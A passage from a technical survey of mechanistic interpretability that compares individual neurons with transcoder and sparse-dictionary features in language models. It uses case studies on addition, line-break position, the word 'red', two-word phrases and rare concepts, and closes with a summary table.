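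$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top}w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert} > 0.4,$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. It has 16 dimensions out of 4,096, so a random direction would score only about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. Zeroing these neurons removes most of the model's ability to add, while zeroing all the others in the layer only lowers accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 86%. Most of that smaller loss comes from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons that matter for those.

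Each of the 28 neurons tracks a kind of remainder. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and a neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to totals of 4, 14 and 24. For each period $T$, the model represents the total $n$ as an angle of $360° \times n/T$ in a separate plane. If the sum is $18 + 4 = 22$, the angles, after removing full turns, are

$$T=2:\ 0°,\qquad T=5:\ 144°,\qquad T=10:\ 72°,\qquad T=20:\ 36°.$$

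Within a group, each neuron writes an arrow in its own direction, with a length set by its activation, and the sum of the arrows points at roughly the right angle. No single neuron represents 22. Neighbouring totals differ very little in angle when the period is 100, so the short periods help to separate them. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to nearby answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

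One neuron with a period of 10 responds to sums that have the same last digit. It responds to seven hours after 06:00 (7 + 6 = 13), seven months after June (7 + 6 = 13), and seventeen hours after 16:00 (17 + 16 = 33). Someone who sorted these examples by topic would probably call neurons like this polysemantic, because the examples include both clock times and dates.

The neurons also show how the layer combines the two numbers. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the gate vector and the second number with the other reading vector. Each neuron then multiplies the two results, so its activation depends on both numbers. A transcoder feature has only one reading direction, so it can't show this arrangement even if it is active on the same sums.

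Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders and found 50, 48 and 87 features that write into the subspace, with the same periods as the neurons. Removing the third transcoder's 87 features harms addition nearly as much as zeroing the 28 neurons. Of these 87 features, 63 closely match neurons, and their activations correlate with those of their neurons at 0.78 on average over all sums of two numbers from 1 to 99. Removing the other 24 as well lowers accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone. Only ten of those 24 are active on any of these sums, so at most ten features can explain the further drop.

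The transcoder recovers roughly the same mechanism with three times as many parts. Feucht and colleagues first found the subspace by training a search on pairs of prompts, rather than by examining neurons or dictionary features. They then looked for neurons that write into it. Without the subspace, they might not have recognised that these 28 neurons, with their odd mixtures of dates and numbers, perform addition.

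### Line breaks

Emails, court rulings and scanned books often have a line break after a fixed number of characters. To predict the next break, a model has to track the current line's length, infer the maximum length, and estimate whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary with 10 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

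Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in the early layers that each respond to a range of positions in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position more precisely. Together, the ten features reconstruct the model's average activation at each of 150 positions quite closely. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. When the researchers changed the position represented in this six-dimensional subspace, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

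The dictionary was useful for discovery. To test whether they needed features at all, the team had first tried to study the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

But the dictionary also made the character count, which is a single number, look complicated by representing it in the circuit as ten units with many connections. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. Once they knew the features lay along a curve, they could describe several steps more simply as movements of the curve.

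An analysis of neurons would miss much of this mechanism because attention heads count the characters. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Later heads compare the count with the line width. Each of these heads attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is a particular distance from its limit. That distance varies between heads, so several heads together give a good estimate of how many characters remain. Features show the quantities that these heads read and write, but explaining the comparison required examining the heads' weights.

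Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B by giving it *Pride and Prejudice* with lines of 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, seven of the eight features with the cleanest peaks each follow the activity of a single neuron as the position changes, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98. One of the seven is active in a similar pattern to its neuron but has different weights, so it isn't a neuron feature by their definition.

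Someone reading neurons in that layer could therefore have found position detectors without a dictionary. Across all layers, however, only 27 of the 142 features that passed an automatic test for peaks were neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider that test too loose. The clean curve appears at around layer 18 in Gemma, much later than in Haiku, but the position subspace has a stronger effect on Gemma's predictions in the first six layers. The result of seven out of eight therefore comes from a layer where position is easy to see, which may not be where the model relies on it most.

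### The word "red"

Sometimes a dictionary feature is clearer than any of the neurons behind it. Shabalin and Piotrowski had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red" and traced the answer through layer 22. Three neurons were active on the word. One responds to "red" and "transparent", among other things, another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-looking fragments such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

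None of the three neurons identifies "red" by itself, but together they can. Suppose the first two each have an activation of 5 on anything they respond to. Their total is 10 for "red" but only 5 for "transparent" or "blue", so a unit that responds only when the total exceeds 7 would be active for "red" alone.

One of the team's own transcoders had features that seem to work in this way. Their strongest examples contain only the word "red", and their writing directions are close to combinations of a few neurons' writing directions. For one feature, with $w_i$ for the writing direction of neuron $i$, the best combination of four was

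$$d_f \approx 0.68\,w_{5039} + 0.38\,w_{7405} + 0.15\,w_{10100} + 0.09\,w_{4137}.$$

The first term is the "red" and "transparent" neuron and the second is the colour neuron. Their combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as preliminary evidence that a transcoder can separate a neuron's different meanings. The evidence comes from one prompt, and the public Gemma Scope transcoder gave a less tidy result. The only relevant features in its circuit were closely related to the three neurons, and one had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". Someone using neurons could also group the three, but they would have to notice that the neurons have "red" in common, a step that a good dictionary makes unnecessary.

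### Two-word phrases

Specific phrases are harder to find in individual neurons than "red" is. The 2023 sparse-probing study found neurons that could detect phrases such as "social security" but also responded to many unrelated ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on 1,500 common phrases from web text. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 passages that end with it and 1,600 that contain only one of its two words. They searched the first six layers for the unit that best separates the two sets, and checked whether the phrase appears in the web passage that most strongly activates that unit.

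| Model | Unit | Phrase appears in the unit's strongest example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Top-$k$ transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

(A Matryoshka transcoder is one whose training requires smaller portions of the dictionary to work without the rest.)

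The neurons still contain the information. In their main text, Shabalin and Piotrowski report an average probing score of 0.988 for neurons, where guessing would score 0.5. That score is probably for several neurons used together, because in their layer-by-layer results for Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron averages between 0.85 and 0.89, and only groups of eight reach 0.98 or more.

A few neurons together can identify a phrase almost perfectly, even though each of them responds more strongly to something else. Superposition predicts this pattern for things that are individually rare. A researcher who reads neurons one at a time, starting from the examples that activate each one most strongly, would almost never discover that a neuron helps to recognise a particular phrase.

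Whether a phrase gets its own feature evidently depends on how researchers train the dictionary. The two Qwen transcoders had almost the same probing scores, but one passed the check about eight times as often as the other. The 75.6% result therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for each phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents phrases the way the transcoder does.

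The mixture-of-experts result suggests that this blind spot may shrink as models gain neurons. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons, nearly nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. More of its phrases could therefore have a neuron that responds mainly to them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the number of neurons may not fully explain the result.

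### Rare, multilingual and abstract concepts

Many of the most striking features in Claude 3 Sonnet represent concepts that nobody has traced to a single neuron in that model, including individual people such as Rosalind Franklin and Amelia Earhart. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on average when Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

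Some features are also abstract. The feature for code errors responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues forced it on, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

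It is hard to say how many of these concepts a study of neurons would have missed. Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of features with their best-matching individual neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The comparison did not cover small groups of neurons.

Neurons can be multilingual. In the Dallas circuit, one neuron for capitals and one for states respond in several languages. The addition neurons are abstract too, responding the same way to months, hours and plain numbers. Rare concepts seem harder for neurons to capture.

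Dictionary features can also describe the residual stream and attention outputs, which have no neurons.

### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries also often lack features for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They used chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to measure how common a word must be to get a feature. A word has a 50% chance of having one when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of features that are ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so the threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features for a 50% chance of having a feature.

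A missing feature doesn't always mean missing information. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. But the information about the boroughs without features could also be in the reconstruction error, which contains up to 35% of the variance for these dictionaries and appears in a circuit diagram only as unlabelled error nodes.

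Weak activity is easy to miss with either unit. Neuron features are active less often than the neurons they resemble, so a circuit built from features leaves out many of the neurons' responses. This may remove noise, or it may hide the related material that Cammarata finds in neurons' weaker activations. Keeping only the strongest neurons can also hide weak activity. In Gemma 3 4B, when a neuron feature is the 32nd most active feature on a token, the median rank of its neuron is about 250, so a circuit limited to the 64 strongest neurons per layer would usually leave that neuron out.

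Dictionaries also make constant activity hard to recognise. Every active feature adds to the sparsity penalty or takes one of a limited number of places, so training discourages features that are active on every token. This may be why the dictionary divides the character count, a continuous signal present at every token in a line, among features that are each active for only part of the line. Constant activity is at least visible in neurons, as in the 12 that Arora and colleagues left out of their circuits. None of these studies measures how much constant activity a dictionary loses.

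Dictionaries are also awkward for following a model through training. Arora and colleagues mention the extra computation as a drawback, though they don't test it. Comparing features across checkpoints may be an even bigger problem. Most features of a wide top-$k$ transcoder don't recur when only the random seed changes, so if a new transcoder were trained at each checkpoint, most features would appear to change even if the model hadn't. Using one dictionary throughout avoids this, but it may lack features for concepts that appear only at stages it wasn't trained on.

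Neurons need no such matching, but their meanings can change during training, so researchers have to check the labels again at each checkpoint.

The table below compares the two units on each kind of finding. "Tested" means researchers ran an experiment with that unit, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the unit works or from related results.

| Kind of finding | Neurons | Dictionary features |
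|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps in recalling a fact | Tested: small groups that change the answer when steered | Tested: specific features that weaken the answer when removed |
| Addition within one MLP layer | Tested: 28 neurons, including how they combine the two numbers | Tested: the same periods, with up to 87 features |
| Position in a line | Tested: single neurons match most of the clean features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B | Tested: ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that divide up one continuous quantity |
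| Two-word phrases | Tested: groups detect them, but single neurons rarely have them as their strongest example | Tested: features for many phrases, depending heavily on the training method |
| Rare names and places | Inferred: mostly spread over several neurons | Tested: found if common enough for the size of the dictionary |
| Computation by attention heads | Inferred: not visible | Tested: features show the heads' inputs and outputs, but not the full mechanism |
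| Weak activity | Tested: present, but easily lost when keeping only the strongest neurons | Tested: neuron features are active less often than their neurons |
| Constant activity | Tested: some neurons are always active | Inferred: left in the error or divided among several features |
| Change during training | Tested: individual neurons followed across checkpoints | Inferred: needs retraining and matching, or one shared dictionary |
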